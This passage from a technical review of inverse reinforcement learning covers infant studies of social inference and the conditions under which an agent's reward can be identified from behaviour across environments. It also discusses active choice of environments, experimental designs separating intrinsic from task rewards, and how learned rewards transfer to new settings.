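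The infants then saw the character choose between the two on level ground. Infants tend to look longer at events they do not expect, and these infants looked longer when the character chose the one it had made less effort for.

| What made the goal costly | Infants | Chose the lower-value goal | Chose the higher-value goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of a barrier | 24 | 28.4 s | 21.8 s |
| Steepness of a ramp | 24 | 30.9 s | 27.1 s |
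| Width of a trench | 32 | 23.1 s | 17.5 s |

Each experiment ruled out some simpler cue. The barriers changed the length and speed of the jump, so the ramps controlled for both, and the trenches then removed the need to climb higher for the preferred goal. The team predicted a direction only for the second and third experiments, and the results matched. Liu and colleagues could not tell whether the infants were thinking of effort or of physical force. The results also concern a preference for someone's company, which need not involve caring about that individual's welfare.

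Inferring helpfulness is harder because the observer must also work out what the other agent wants. Ullman and colleagues made 24 animations of a Large agent and a Small agent in a maze with a flower and a tree. The Small agent wanted to reach either the flower or the tree. The Large agent, which could push both the Small agent and a boulder, either had one of these same goals or wanted to help or hinder the Small agent. Twenty adults judged the Large agent's goal at four points in each animation, which gave 96 stimuli.

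The model computes how soft-optimal agents with each combination of goals and weights would behave, then uses Bayes' rule to find which combination best explains the movements so far. In one animation, the Large agent passes over both the tree and the flower, which fits several goals. Hindering becomes the best explanation only when the Large agent moves to block the Small agent's path.

The model's probabilities correlated with people's judgments at 0.83 overall, 0.86 for helping and 0.81 for hindering. A second model, which used ten visual cues such as the distance between the agents, reached 0.77 overall. These overall figures are close, but the cue-based model had the advantage of being fitted by regression to the same judgments it was predicting. The researchers also chose the range of weights in their own model to fit the data. The study shows how people attribute motives but does not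 test whether they are right, since the animated agents had no motives beyond those the designers gave them.

Hamlin, Ullman and colleagues (2013), in *The mentalistic basis of core social cognition*, used a similar Bayesian model to test whether 10-month-olds judge helpers by the mental states behind their actions. A later model in *PHASE* (2021) infers social weights and physical goals together in scenes where agents push each other and objects around. *PHASE* reports that once two agents are in contact, it is often unclear which goal one of them is blocking. The earlier part of the scene can make this clear, because the victim was still pursuing its goal undisturbed. An observer who wants to measure an agent's concern for a partner should therefore also watch the partner acting alone.

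Effort can be ambiguous in the same way when the observer is judging a helper. *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* offers two explanations for the preference in its title. The toddlers may value help that meets a greater need. Or they may reason, like the infants, that someone who attempts a steeper hill must want to reach the top more, so the help brings that person a larger reward.

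### When the agents respond to one another

In the giving experiments, both payoffs were known and the recipient did nothing. *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (Liu and Lin, 2026) considers an observer who knows much less. This observer knows the discount factor but allows the agent's reward to be any function r(s,a,b) of the state, the agent's action and its partner's action. Random shocks affect all the agents' choices, and the agents respond to each other. The observer sees how each agent behaves and treats the partner's policy as part of the agent's environment.

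Liu and Lin prove that new partners and new rules each provide information that the other cannot. If the rules never change, one number per state stays unidentified however many partners the agent meets, again because of potential shaping. The shaping term depends on where each pair of actions leads, so averaging it over any partner's actions gives a shaping term for the dynamics the agent faces with that partner.

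New rules cannot make up for having too few partners, because behaviour reveals only averages over what the partner does. Suppose the agent enjoys hearing its colleague whistle. If each colleague whistles equally often in both rooms, nothing the agent does changes how much whistling it hears, so it behaves like an agent that is indifferent to whistling, even if the observer changes where the doors lead. To detect the preference, the observer needs colleagues who whistle more in one room than in the other.

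A count for two rooms and a partner with two actions shows how many partners are necessary. Consider changes to the reward that depend on the room and the partner's action but not on the agent's own action. There are four such numbers. A change stays hidden if its average is the same in both rooms with every partner, which is one equation per partner. Two partners leave at least two free numbers. One of these is the harmless constant, so the observer needs a third partner to remove the other. In general, with M states and B possible actions by the partner, the minimum is

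(MB − 1) / (M − 1), rounded up

With at least this many partners and two sets of rules, some designs identify r(s,a,b) up to a constant, but one with three colleagues who all whistle evenly would not.

Restricting the reward reduces how much variation the observer needs to see. If the reward does not depend on the partner's action, two suitable partners can be enough under a single set of rules, which agrees with the earlier result for r(s,a) in two environments. With several partners who each act in one of two ways, the number of policies needed grows exponentially with the number of partners if the reward is unrestricted, but only linearly if their effects add up. If the observer knows both payoffs and only has to infer w and the temperature, as in the parcel example, a few prices are enough.

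An experimenter can also change how the partner behaves by paying it, which Liu and Lin point out counts as a new policy rather than new rules. However, their theorem requires the agent's reward to stay the same across environments, and an agent that cares about its partner also cares whether the partner gets paid. The experimenter would have to include the payment's effect on the agent's reward in the model, which requires knowing the weight the experiment is meant to measure.

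Three partners who take an action with probabilities of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 can be enough in principle, but partners this similar are not much use in practice. Liu and Lin show that when the differences between partners' policies are ten times smaller, the observer needs about a hundred times as much data to measure how the reward depends on one partner's action. If the reward depends on what two partners do jointly, the observer needs about ten thousand times as much, because both partners have to change their behaviour before the joint effect shows. Adding more sets of rules does not improve these rates.

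One illustration uses data on American Airlines and its rival Southwest on 241 US routes from 2016 to 2019. Southwest was active in 95 per cent of the 2,204 route-quarters, so there was little variation in its behaviour to learn from. Even the best-measured effect of Southwest's presence on American's payoff had a confidence interval about six times as wide as the range of American's observed behaviour. A model in which American ignored Southwest also fitted the data.

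## Choosing environments and estimating from limited data

Southwest's behaviour on American's routes varied too little to reveal much about American's payoffs. Two environments can pass the rank test and still be just as uninformative, because the test assumes the observer knows both policies and both sets of dynamics exactly. An observer with limited data also needs to know how much a small error in the observations would change the estimated reward.

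### When two environments are almost the same

In the two-room example, one environment leaves open the difference d between the values of the two rooms, and the true d is 1. Suppose the door in the second environment jams with probability p whenever the agent tries to switch rooms, and nothing else changes. For every reward that fits the first environment, the log-odds of choosing the action that normally leads to B become

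0.9 − 0.9pd / (10 − 9p)

If the door never jams, the log-odds are 0.9 whatever d is. If it sometimes jams, they fall below 0.9 by an amount proportional to d, so the observer can find d by dividing the fall by 0.9p/(10 − 9p). When the door seldom jams, this divisor is close to zero, so dividing by it magnifies any error in the observed fall.

| Chance that the door jams | True agent chooses the B-bound action | Error in d if the fall is off by 0.01 | Choices needed in each environment for a standard error of 0.1 in d |
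|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (locked) | 50% | 0.011 | 1,100 |
| 50% | 69.4% | 0.12 | 140,000 |
| 10% | 70.9% | 1.0 | 10 million |
| 1% | 71.1% | 11 | 1.2 billion |

Telling the rival rewards apart takes more than a hundred times as many observations with a door that jams half the time as with a locked door. Compared with a door that always works, the jamming door halves the chance that each attempt succeeds, but it also raises the advantage of being in B over being in A from 1 to 1.82, because an agent that leaves B may take longer to get back. These two effects nearly cancel. An experimenter should therefore judge environments by how differently the rival rewards would make an agent behave in them, which may have little to do with how different the environments look.

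### A margin for estimated dynamics

Observers usually have to estimate the dynamics too, and random errors in the estimated probabilities can make the rank test misleading because they make dependent equations look independent. For example, if the estimated probability of rain varied very slightly with the agent's actions, the test could pass even though rain is exogenous and the reward cannot be identified.

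Rolland and colleagues deal with this by looking at the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches vectors in different directions. The rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. One of them is always zero because of the free constant, so passing the test requires the second smallest, σ, to be positive. (Their theorem calls σ an eigenvalue, but the proof uses singular values.) Suppose each estimated transition matrix differs from the true one by at most ε, in the sense that the error stretches no vector by more than that factor. Then the true environments pass the rank test if the σ calculated from the estimates satisfies

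σ > ε √(2|A|) max(γ₁, γ₂)

The right-hand side is the most that the errors could have added to σ. It grows with the number of actions because each action has its own transition matrix with its own errors, and the 2 accounts for the two environments. The discount factor appears because the equations multiply every transition probability by it. If σ is larger than the right-hand side, errors alone cannot explain why σ is positive. Otherwise, the environments may still pass, but the observer can't be sure.

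For the two rooms, the margin is 1.8ε. Comparing the working door with a locked one gives a σ of 0.095, so the observer can tolerate an error of about 2.6 percentage points in the estimated chance that the door opens. If the locked door is replaced with one that jams once in a hundred attempts, σ falls to 0.0007 and the tolerable error to about 0.02 percentage points. Rolland and colleagues show that the error in the estimated dynamics shrinks with the square root of the number of observed transitions, so the jamming door would require about 20,000 times as many transitions as the locked one.

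Exceeding the margin guarantees a unique answer, but the estimate can still be wrong. If the observer thinks the door jams once in a hundred attempts and it actually jams twice, the estimate of d is about 2 instead of 1. An error about the lock has less effect. If the lock gives way once in a hundred attempts without the observer knowing, the estimate is 0.91.

### Fitting the reward to demonstrations

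Rolland and colleagues recover the reward by putting the logarithms of the action probabilities into the equations and solving them by least squares. This works when the observer knows the policies. With a short record, the logarithms are unreliable because the observer can only roughly estimate the probability of a rare action, and an action that never occurs in the record has an estimated probability of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity.

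Another approach is to find the reward under which a soft-optimal agent would, on average, behave as the demonstrator did. For a single environment and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrated runs. The proof doesn't assume that the demonstrations cover every state. They also show that no method can do much better when the dynamics are deterministic and the features can express the true reward. But their measure of error ignores changes in the reward that leave behaviour in that environment the same, so the result doesn't reduce uncertainty about potential shaping.

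### Curvature as information

Villin and colleagues extend this result to several environments and let the observer choose among them. They have in mind, for example, a robotics laboratory that can easily change an object's friction but needs a skilled operator's time for each demonstration. In each round, the observer picks one environment from a fixed list, records one or more runs of fixed length and updates the estimated reward. The features can be as general as one per state-action pair, and the observer knows the temperature.

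They measure information by the curvature of the optimal value, which is the most that a soft-optimal agent can obtain in an environment, as a function of the reward weights. The slope with respect to one weight is the amount of the corresponding feature that the agent collects. The curvature is how fast that slope changes, so it measures how strongly behaviour responds to the reward. A few demonstrations are enough to measure the reward in a direction where the curvature is high, but if the curvature is zero, no number of demonstrations in that environment will help.

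For a single choice between two actions at temperature 1, the curvature with respect to the log-odds is π(1 − π), where π is the probability of choosing one of them. The curvature is 0.25 for an agent that chooses 50/50, 0.21 for one that chooses 71/29, and 0.01 for one that picks the same action 99 per cent of the time.

The directions with positive curvature form what Villin and colleagues call the environment's identifiable subspace. Behind a locked door, a reward for pressing "switch" has positive curvature, while a reward for being in B has none, because neither action changes where the agent is. With a working door, both have positive curvature, but potential shaping has none. Each environment reveals two independent combinations of the reward's four entries. Together they reveal three, and what remains is the harmless constant. (This count is for tasks that continue indefinitely. When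 runs have a known end, even one environment can reveal more.)

The identifiable subspace does not depend on the agent's reward. Before seeing any demonstration, the observer can therefore simulate an agent that acts at random to work out what could be learned from each environment.

### Choosing the next environment

After each round, the observer adds the curvature of the environment just visited to a running total. It then scores every environment on the list, favouring those with high curvature in directions where the total is still low, and visits the one with the highest score. Villin and colleagues prove that, once the estimate is good enough, the same score limits how badly an agent trained on the estimated reward could do in that environment. The most informative environment in which to watch the demonstrator is therefore also the one where an agent trained on the current estimate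 could perform worst.

Although the subspace doesn't depend on the reward, the amount of curvature does, so a poor early estimate may lead the observer to choose the wrong environment. The proof therefore requires a warm-up, in which the observer visits each environment in turn until there is enough information in every identifiable direction. The amount needed depends on the unknown reward and rises with the fourth power of the length of a run. Nobody can calculate the right length for the warm-up in practice, so the team used a third of the demonstrations for it.

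The guarantee concerns the loss in the worst environment on the list, which is how far an agent trained on the estimated reward falls short of the demonstrator. For deterministic dynamics, and apart from logarithmic factors, the bound on the loss is proportional to

λD² / N

where D is the number of independent directions that the listed environments reveal between them and N is the total number of demonstrations. Doubling the demonstrations roughly halves the bound. The length of the list affects only the warm-up, so adding redundant environments does little harm later on. The loss grows with the square of the error in the reward, so making the reward itself ten times more accurate takes about a hundred times as many demonstrations.

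More demonstrations cannot reduce the error in directions that no listed environment reveals. For an environment outside the list, the bound has a second term that depends on how strongly behaviour there responds to those directions, and this term doesn't shrink as N grows. If every listed environment had a working door, the observer could never rule out the rival reward and might mispredict what the agent does when the door is locked. Adding environments helps only if they reveal some of the missing directions. In a 400-state grid where wind pushes the agent about, Rolland and colleagues found that adding wind patterns narrowed down the reward until there were four, after which further patterns added nothing.

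Using the wrong temperature causes another error that more data cannot remove. The error doesn't affect predictions made with the same temperature for the same task, but it makes the estimated split between intrinsic and task reward wrong.

### Tests on random environments and mazes

*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) presents an earlier method that also chooses environments as it goes along, looking for those in which the current estimate is expected to perform worst. In experiments, this gave more transferable rewards from fewer demonstrations than choosing environments at random, but the paper proves no guarantee. The method also takes a lot of computation. Just to choose the environment for round k, it has to solve a number of reinforcement learning problems that grows with k times the length of the list, whereas the newer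 method reuses policies it has already computed.

Villin and colleagues compared the two methods and several others on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each list contained ten environments with deterministic dynamics, and the team controlled how much these environments differed by measuring the angle between the sets of reward changes that are undetectable in each. Ignoring the constant, this angle in the two rooms is 42 degrees between the working door and the locked one, and 0.03 degrees between the working door and one that jams once in a hundred attempts.

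When all ten environments were equivalent, it made no difference which ones the observer chose. When they were all about equally different, the active method visited them about equally often. The method was most useful when some environments were much more distinctive than others, in which case it concentrated on the most unusual environment and on those that had the most in common with the rest.

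After 100 demonstrations, the team tested every method in 1,000 unseen environments with random dynamics. The table gives the loss in the worst environment, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs.

| Method | List with even differences | List with uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design (Buening and colleagues) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
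| Every environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Adversarial imitation in one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| One policy trained to imitate across environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

Active choice without a warm-up reduced the loss by about a third on the uneven lists, compared with taking environments in turn, but only slightly on the even lists. A reward learned in one environment did worse than copying the behaviour, so learning a reward does not guarantee better transfer when the observer has seen only one set of dynamics.

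The second experiment used mazes of 49 cells, each with three goals worth different amounts. Choosing from a list of 100 mazes, the active method without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60.

About a third of the mazes were unsolvable because walls cut off every goal, but the active method often chose them. If the rest of such a maze is open, the demonstrator wanders at random, which shows that it values all the cells it can reach equally. In a solvable maze, the observer might not be able to tell whether the demonstrator is heading for the goal or enjoys the corridor that leads there. The locked door resolves the same kind of ambiguity in the two rooms.

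The warm-up that the proof requires made the results worse. On the uneven lists, using a third of the demonstrations for it raised the loss by about 15 per cent, and using all of them roughly tripled it. Villin and colleagues regard a short warm-up as an easy safeguard against poor early estimates. It may be more useful with people than it was here, since the simulated demonstrators were exactly soft-optimal and the observer knew their temperature.

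The team also tried choosing all the environments in advance, using a reward of zero as the initial guess. On the random environments, one version of this did almost as well as choosing step by step. In the mazes, it did worse than taking the environments in turn. One likely reason is that an agent with no reward wanders and seldom reaches distant goals, so its behaviour is a poor guide to which environments would make a real demonstrator informative.

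### A crossed design for the split

In all these experiments the demonstrator's total reward stays the same, so separating its intrinsic and task parts also requires a known change in the task reward. The results so far suggest a simple design with four conditions, pairing each of two dynamics with each of two task rewards (one of them zero), and a fifth condition held out as a test.

In the two-room setup, the first four conditions vary whether the door works or is locked and whether the agent gets nothing or 0.5 each time it chooses "stay". In the fifth, the experimenter rewires the doors so that "stay" and "switch" swap effects, and pays 0.5 for each step in room A. The table gives the probability that an agent in room A chooses "switch".

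| Agent | Door works, no pay | Door works, paid to "stay" | Door locked, no pay | Door locked, paid to "stay" | Held out: rewired, paid to be in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being in B is worth 1, temperature 1 | 71% | 65% | 50% | 38% | 39% |
| Being in B is worth 2, temperature 2 | 71% | 68% | 50% | 44% | 34% |
| Rival reward, temperature 1 | 71% | 65% | 71% | 60% | 79% |

The two unpaid conditions identify the intrinsic reward up to a constant and a scale factor, and the lock rules out the rival. Because neither condition pays coins, this part of the result does not depend on how much the agent values them.

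Paying the agent behind the locked door lets the observer determine the scale. Neither action has any consequences there, so the payment lowers the log-odds of "switch" by exactly 0.5/λ. The observer can then calculate the temperature λ without knowing the discount factor or how far ahead the agent plans.

The observer can now predict what the agent will do when it is paid and the door works, so that condition tests whether the payment and the intrinsic reward add together when the agent must also consider where its actions lead. The four conditions give eight probabilities, one for each room in each condition. There are four unknowns, three for the intrinsic reward (leaving out the constant) and one for the temperature, so four of the eight probabilities can serve as checks.

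The observer should write down a prediction for the held-out condition before looking at the behaviour in it. This condition has new dynamics and a new payment, and the three agents in the table behave differently in it. If the prediction fails, the intrinsic reward may not be constant.

### Choices that confound the parts

Running only two conditions, the working door without payment and the locked door with it, gives four probabilities. If the payment is for choosing "stay", these determine the four unknowns but leave no data for checking the model. If the payment is for being in A, they do not determine even the temperature, because an agent behind a locked door can't change which room it is in. In that case, the first two agents in the table would behave identically in both conditions.

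Some added rewards are uninformative even when the door works. Suppose the experimenter adds a reward of 0.9 for entering B, −0.1 for each step the agent stays there and −1 for leaving. This is potential shaping, so the observer learns nothing about the temperature from it.

The size of the payment also matters. Suppose an observer wants to estimate 1/λ behind the locked door with a standard error of 0.1, and the true temperature is 1. A payment of 0.5 requires about 3,300 choices with the payment and as many without it. A payment of 2.8 requires about 290 of each. A payment of 10 requires about 22,000 of each, because the agent almost always chooses "stay" and it takes many choices to estimate how often it doesn't. The best payment depends on the temperature, so it makes sense to start small and adjust, as the halving procedure does with the task reward.

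Although payments cannot replace the lock, they can also make a very determined agent's choices more informative. If being in B were worth 5, the agent would head there 99 per cent of the time. Paying it 5 for each step in A would make it choose A and B equally often, and each choice would then give about 23 times as much information.

Changing the dynamics must not change anything else that the agent cares about. If the experimenter keeps the door shut by posting a guard, the agent may dislike the guard, and the observer will mistake that dislike for part of the agent's attitude to the rooms. The agent also needs time to discover the lock and the payment before the observer starts recording.

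The order of the conditions can cause a similar problem, since an agent may be bored or better practised by the time it reaches the last one. Running the four conditions in one order and then in reverse largely cancels a steady drift. Using a different agent for each condition avoids the drift, but only works if the agents have the same intrinsic reward and temperature.

The hardest part is still ensuring that a condition meant to have no task reward has none. An agent that wants to please the experimenter has a hidden task in every condition, including the held-out one, so correctly predicting its behaviour there would not reveal that task.

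### When nobody can choose the environments

Economists and most people who study animals in the wild can't change the environment themselves, so they have to rely on changes that happen anyway. Rolland and colleagues note that one agent in changing surroundings can take the place of several agents in different environments, as long as its reward stays fixed and it adapts to each change. They think this is especially promising in economics, where conditions change constantly.

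An observer can calculate the rank and σ in advance to see whether the available changes are worth studying. If there are many records that take effort to process, the observer can rank them with the version of the active method that chooses everything in advance. That version's poor results in the mazes suggest that the observer should still sample a few records of every kind first.

Natural changes often alter the dynamics and the task at the same time. A rail strike closes some routes, but it may also cancel the meeting that a commuter was travelling to. The observer can't separate the two effects without knowing how much the task reward changed. Occasions when only one of them changed are more useful, such as a closed road on an ordinary working day or a new bonus scheme while every road was open. The observer can use these occasions to fill the cells of the crossed design one at a time.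 In the two-room example, any three of the four cells are enough if the payment is for choosing "stay". If no unpaid condition exists, the observer can compare two known payments instead of comparing one payment with zero.

If the environments vary too little, the observer can use known deadlines or a short list of reward features. If neither is available, the observer should report how uncertain the reward is. Suppose the only change available is a door that jams one time in ten, and the record contains 1,000 choices with each door. The standard error of d is then about 10. An estimate of 1 would be compatible with the rival reward, for which d is 0, and even with the agent that gains 9 by entering B and loses 9 by leaving, for which d is −9.

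## What the split buys when the agent meets a new environment

Rewards this different can still lead to the same prediction. Whether they do depends on whether the new environment changes the dynamics, the task, or both.

### Three kinds of transfer

In the two-room example, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step it spends in room B, 0.7 for the coffee and 0.3 for the company. The discount factor is 0.9, and the observer knows the temperature is 1.

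If only the dynamics change, the total reward stays the same, so the observer doesn't need to split it. Suppose somebody rewires the doors so that "stay" and "switch" swap effects. The agent learns to use the other action and still heads for B 71 per cent of the time. It would do the same under a different split, with the coffee worth 5 and the company −4. But to predict behaviour under any new dynamics, the observer must know the total up to a constant. The rival reward, which gives 0.9 for the action that used to lead to B, fits the original behaviour but would lead the observer to predict that the agent will now head for B only 29 per cent of the time.

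If only the task changes, the observer has to replace one task reward with another:

new total = old total − old task reward + new task reward

Suppose the coffee machine moves to room A. A step in A is now worth 0.7, and a step in B is worth only 0.3, for the company there. The log-odds of heading for B are 0.9 × (0.3 − 0.7) = −0.36, so the agent goes to B 41 per cent of the time. An observer who believes the rival reward makes the same prediction, because the rival differs from the true total by potential shaping, and swapping one known task reward for another doesn't change that difference. Shaping doesn't affect behaviour while the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same, so the observer needs to know the intrinsic reward only up to shaping.

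Here the observer only needs to know how the task reward changed. If the coffee got worse by 0.2, the new total in B would be 0.8, whatever the coffee was worth before. The full value of the old task reward matters when a different task replaces the old one.

If the doors and the task both change, the errors combine. The observer with the rival reward now predicts that the agent will head for B 10 per cent of the time, while the true figure is still 41 per cent. To predict behaviour under arbitrary new dynamics and a new task that the observer knows, the observer needs the intrinsic reward up to a constant.

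The table gives the predicted probability that the agent heads for B.

| What the observer uses | Doors rewired, coffee in B | Original doors, coffee in A | Doors rewired, coffee in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct total, correctly split | 71% | 41% | 41% |
| Rival total, with the old coffee reward subtracted | 29% | 41% | 10% |
| Correct total, with the old coffee reward kept as if it were intrinsic | 71% | 57% | 57% |
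| Task reward alone | 65% | 35% | 35% |

The third row shows what happens when the observer carries over an old task reward as if it were intrinsic. The observer concludes that the agent has a lasting preference for B, when it mostly wanted the coffee, and so expects it to prefer B when it prefers A. Ignoring the intrinsic reward would have been less harmful in this example, because the coffee made up most of the total. The observer also can't see the mistake until the task changes, because the first column is correct.

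An observer who assumed a temperature of 2, and so split the total wrongly, would also predict 57 per cent instead of 41 after the coffee machine moved.

### Why the principles should travel

Amin and colleagues have the last column in mind when they connect their theory to AI safety. A common worry in that field is that designers will specify the wrong reward, as with the car that parks perfectly but boxes in its neighbours. In their model, this problem disappears if the machine has learned θ from people doing other things, because the constraints the designer left unstated carry over and the designer only has to supply R.

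Both kinds of error in the table therefore become safety problems. A machine might learn a habit, like the rival reward, that served the principle only under the old dynamics. It might also mistake an old goal for a principle. For example, a robot that learned from couriers could bring their hurry into a hospital along with their care for fragile parcels. The common-sense rewards that Glazer and colleagues learned for a robot arm carried over to other tasks much better after training on several tasks than on one, as one would expect if variety helps to remove these old habits and goals.

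### Predicting without identifying

Knowing the reward up to a constant is enough for every new environment, but the observer may care about only one. Rolland and colleagues give the exact condition under which two observed environments "generalise" to a third, meaning that every reward compatible with behaviour in the first two leads to the right behaviour in the third. It uses the same matrices as their identification test:

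rank for all three environments = rank for the first two + |S|

The third environment adds |S| unknowns, one for the value of each state there. If its equations raise the rank by exactly |S|, they only determine those unknowns. The observer would then learn nothing more about the reward by watching the agent in the third environment, so the remaining ambiguity cannot affect what the agent does there. If the rank rises by more, some reward that fits the first two environments gives the wrong behaviour in the third.

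In the three-room building, observing the agent without locks and then with the way from A to C locked gave rank 4 and left the value of B free. Suppose that in a new environment, anyone who tries to go from B to C ends up in A. The rank for all three environments is 7, which is 4 + 3, so the observer can predict the agent's behaviour exactly. The change only moves probability between A and C, and the observer can already compare those two rooms after seeing the agent with the first lock. Locking the way from A to B instead would give rank 8, and the prediction could fail.

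The condition also covers a new task if the observer knows how the task reward changes. Every candidate for the total reward then changes by the same amount, so the differences between candidates still have no effect in the third environment. To predict behaviour in one particular environment, the observer therefore needs to know the intrinsic reward only up to changes that don't affect behaviour there.

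Rolland and colleagues tested this on their windy grid, where the environments differ in how often each wind blows. The observer cannot fully identify the reward because the wind direction is exogenous, and a fifth wind pattern added no information to the first four. Four patterns were still enough for the generalisation condition to hold for other patterns. An agent trained on the recovered reward behaved correctly under a pattern the observer had never seen, even though that reward differed from the true one.

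The team suspects that the number four comes from the four wind directions. That would make sense, because a wind pattern consists of four probabilities that add up to one, and any fifth pattern is a weighted combination of four sufficiently different ones. But the test changed only these probabilities, so it gives no reason to expect good predictions if somebody also remapped the agent's controls.

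The investment model, whose rank of 552 was well short of the required 799, gave a similar result. The standard deviation of the productivity shocks was 0.02 and 0.04 in the two observed environments and 0.6 in the third, fifteen times the larger of the two. The condition still held, which means that the rank for all three was 552 + 400 = 952, and the recovered reward predicted how the firm would invest. An economist could therefore forecast this firm's response to much larger shocks without identifying its true reward. If the rate at which machines wear out changed, the economist would have to check the condition again, because that would alter how investment turns into capital.

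If only the discount factor changes, observing behaviour at two discount factors is enough to predict it at any third, provided that some action "commutes" with all the others. Two actions commute if their order does not affect where the agent is likely to end up. An action that leaves everything unchanged always commutes with the others, but waiting may not if the weather changes in the meantime. In a grid, going up and then right leads to the same square as going right and then up, except at the edges. Rolland and colleagues found that prediction worked in their grid despite the edges, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. They also give an example with two non-commuting actions where prediction fails.

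### How far two ambiguities overlap

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how badly transfer can fail when two environments pass the rank test but the observer knows the policies only approximately. In its example, an agent moves between two states and gets a reward of 1 for each step in state 1. In the first environment, the agent goes to state 0 with probability 0.75 whatever it does. In the second, that probability is 0.25, except that one action in one state raises it by a small amount β.

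The agent has no control in the first environment and almost none in the second, although the two look very different. A reward with the opposite sign therefore explains its behaviour perfectly in the first and almost perfectly in the second. The pair passes the rank test for any β above zero, but an observer with slightly inaccurate data could easily settle on the reversed reward. The observer would then predict that, in the two rooms with working doors, the agent heads for B 29 per cent of the time instead of 71.

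Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank test with a set of angles. In each environment, the reward changes that do not affect behaviour form a linear space with |S| dimensions. The first "principal angle" between two such spaces is the smallest angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only directions perpendicular to those already chosen in the same space. The first angle is always zero, because adding a constant to the reward does not affect behaviour in either environment. The second is above zero exactly when the two environments pass the rank test.

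A large second angle is good for an observer who watches the agent in both environments. Suppose the agent's behaviour in each falls short of the best possible under the estimated reward by at most some small amount. In any new environment, an agent trained on that estimate then falls short under the true reward by at most

(shortfall in the observed environments) / (C × sin²(second angle / 2))

where C depends on the temperature, the discount factor and the range of possible rewards, among other things.

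In the two rooms, the second angle between the original and the rewired doors is 84 degrees, twice the angle for the locked door. If C stays the same, this makes the bound about 3.5 times tighter. With the door that jams once in a hundred attempts, the bound is about two million times looser than with the locked door.

These comparisons are more useful than the bound itself. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a temperature of 1, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's formula for C allows the loss in a new environment to be about 10¹⁷ times the shortfall in the working and locked rooms, even under the most favourable assumptions. They acknowledge that the constants are large and describe the worst case. They also find that the guarantee weakens as the temperature falls, because an agent that rarely lapses reveals less about its rewards.

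An observer who has seen only one environment can predict behaviour in a new one more safely when the largest angle between the two is small, because nearly every reward change that goes unnoticed in the first environment then has little effect in the second. In the two rooms, only one angle can differ from zero, so the same 84-degree angle makes the rewired doors very informative and makes it risky to predict behaviour there from the original doors alone.

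One test of the theory used a grid with wind, where the observer saw one agent in a north wind and another in an east wind. The second angle grew as the wind got stronger. Stronger winds also gave reward estimates closer to the true reward, with between a thousand and a million demonstrations from each agent. Those estimates transferred better to a south wind and to a grid without wind in which each control moved the agent in a different direction from before.

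### Small changes and extreme rewards

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a small change in the dynamics changes the angles only slightly, so a reward learned in one environment should work nearly as well in a very similar one. Skalse and Abate are much more pessimistic. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1. Within the observed environment, all rewards that fit a soft-optimal policy are at distance 0 from each other. But if the dynamics change even in a single state, some of these rewards are at the maximum distance of 1 in the new environment. The same is true after any change in the discount factor, unless the agent's actions never affect where it goes.

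The two results differ because Skalse and Abate allow rewards of any size and let the reward depend on where the agent lands. Suppose an agent in the two rooms loses 1,000 in reward whenever it tries to leave A and fails. While the door works, this never happens, so the agent behaves like one without the penalty. If the door starts to jam once in a hundred attempts, the penalty averages 10 per attempt. The agent then tries to leave A only 11 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for an agent without the penalty.

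Changing the discount factor can expose an equally extreme reward. Suppose an agent receives −180 for moving from A to B, 21 for staying in B, 201 for moving back to A and 0 for staying in A. At a discount factor of 0.9, it moves from A to B 71 per cent of the time, as does an ordinary agent that receives 1 for each step in B. At 0.89, the ordinary agent still does so 71 per cent of the time, but the first agent does so only 25 per cent of the time.

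An observer who knows that no reward is larger than 1 can rule out both agents. The bound for a single observed environment relies on such a limit, because it grows with the square of the largest distance between any two rewards the observer considers possible. The negative results therefore matter most when the observer has no idea how strongly the agent might feel about something that has not happened yet. An observer who has only watched people on ordinary days may well be in that position with rare disasters.

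### When several rewards remain

If no further environments are available, the observer has to choose among the rewards that fit the demonstrations. More demonstrations of the same kind will not identify the right one. Villin and colleagues show that this holds even when the observer picks the most informative environments from a list.

One solution is to restrict the form of the reward. Fu, Luo and Levine introduced adversarial inverse reinforcement learning in 2018 as an early attempt to learn rewards that still hold when the dynamics change. To do this, they assumed that the reward depends only on the state. In the two rooms, that assumption rules out the rival reward and gives the right prediction for the rewired doors. But if the agent did enjoy pressing the button, the assumption would lead us to predict that it heads for B 71 per cent of the time after the rewiring, when the true figure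 would be 29 per cent.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort the alternatives by how they handle the remaining ambiguity about the reward. Many popular methods pick any reward that fits the observed behaviour, without accounting for the others. A cautious method chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over the rewards that fit, but this policy can be hard to compute and may be too conservative. A third group minimises the average loss over those rewards.

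Suppose the observer of the two rooms knows only that every entry of the reward lies between −1 and 1. With the doors rewired, the rewards that fit the original behaviour predict that the agent goes to B anywhere from 13 to 86 per cent of the time. An agent that follows the equally weighted average of these rewards goes there 49 per cent of the time. This is a reasonable hedge for a robot that has to act, but a poor description of an agent that prefers B. Lazzati and Metelli also point out that equal weights make some policies more likely than others before the observer has seen any behaviour, and they propose different weights to correct this.

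### Guarantees from limited data

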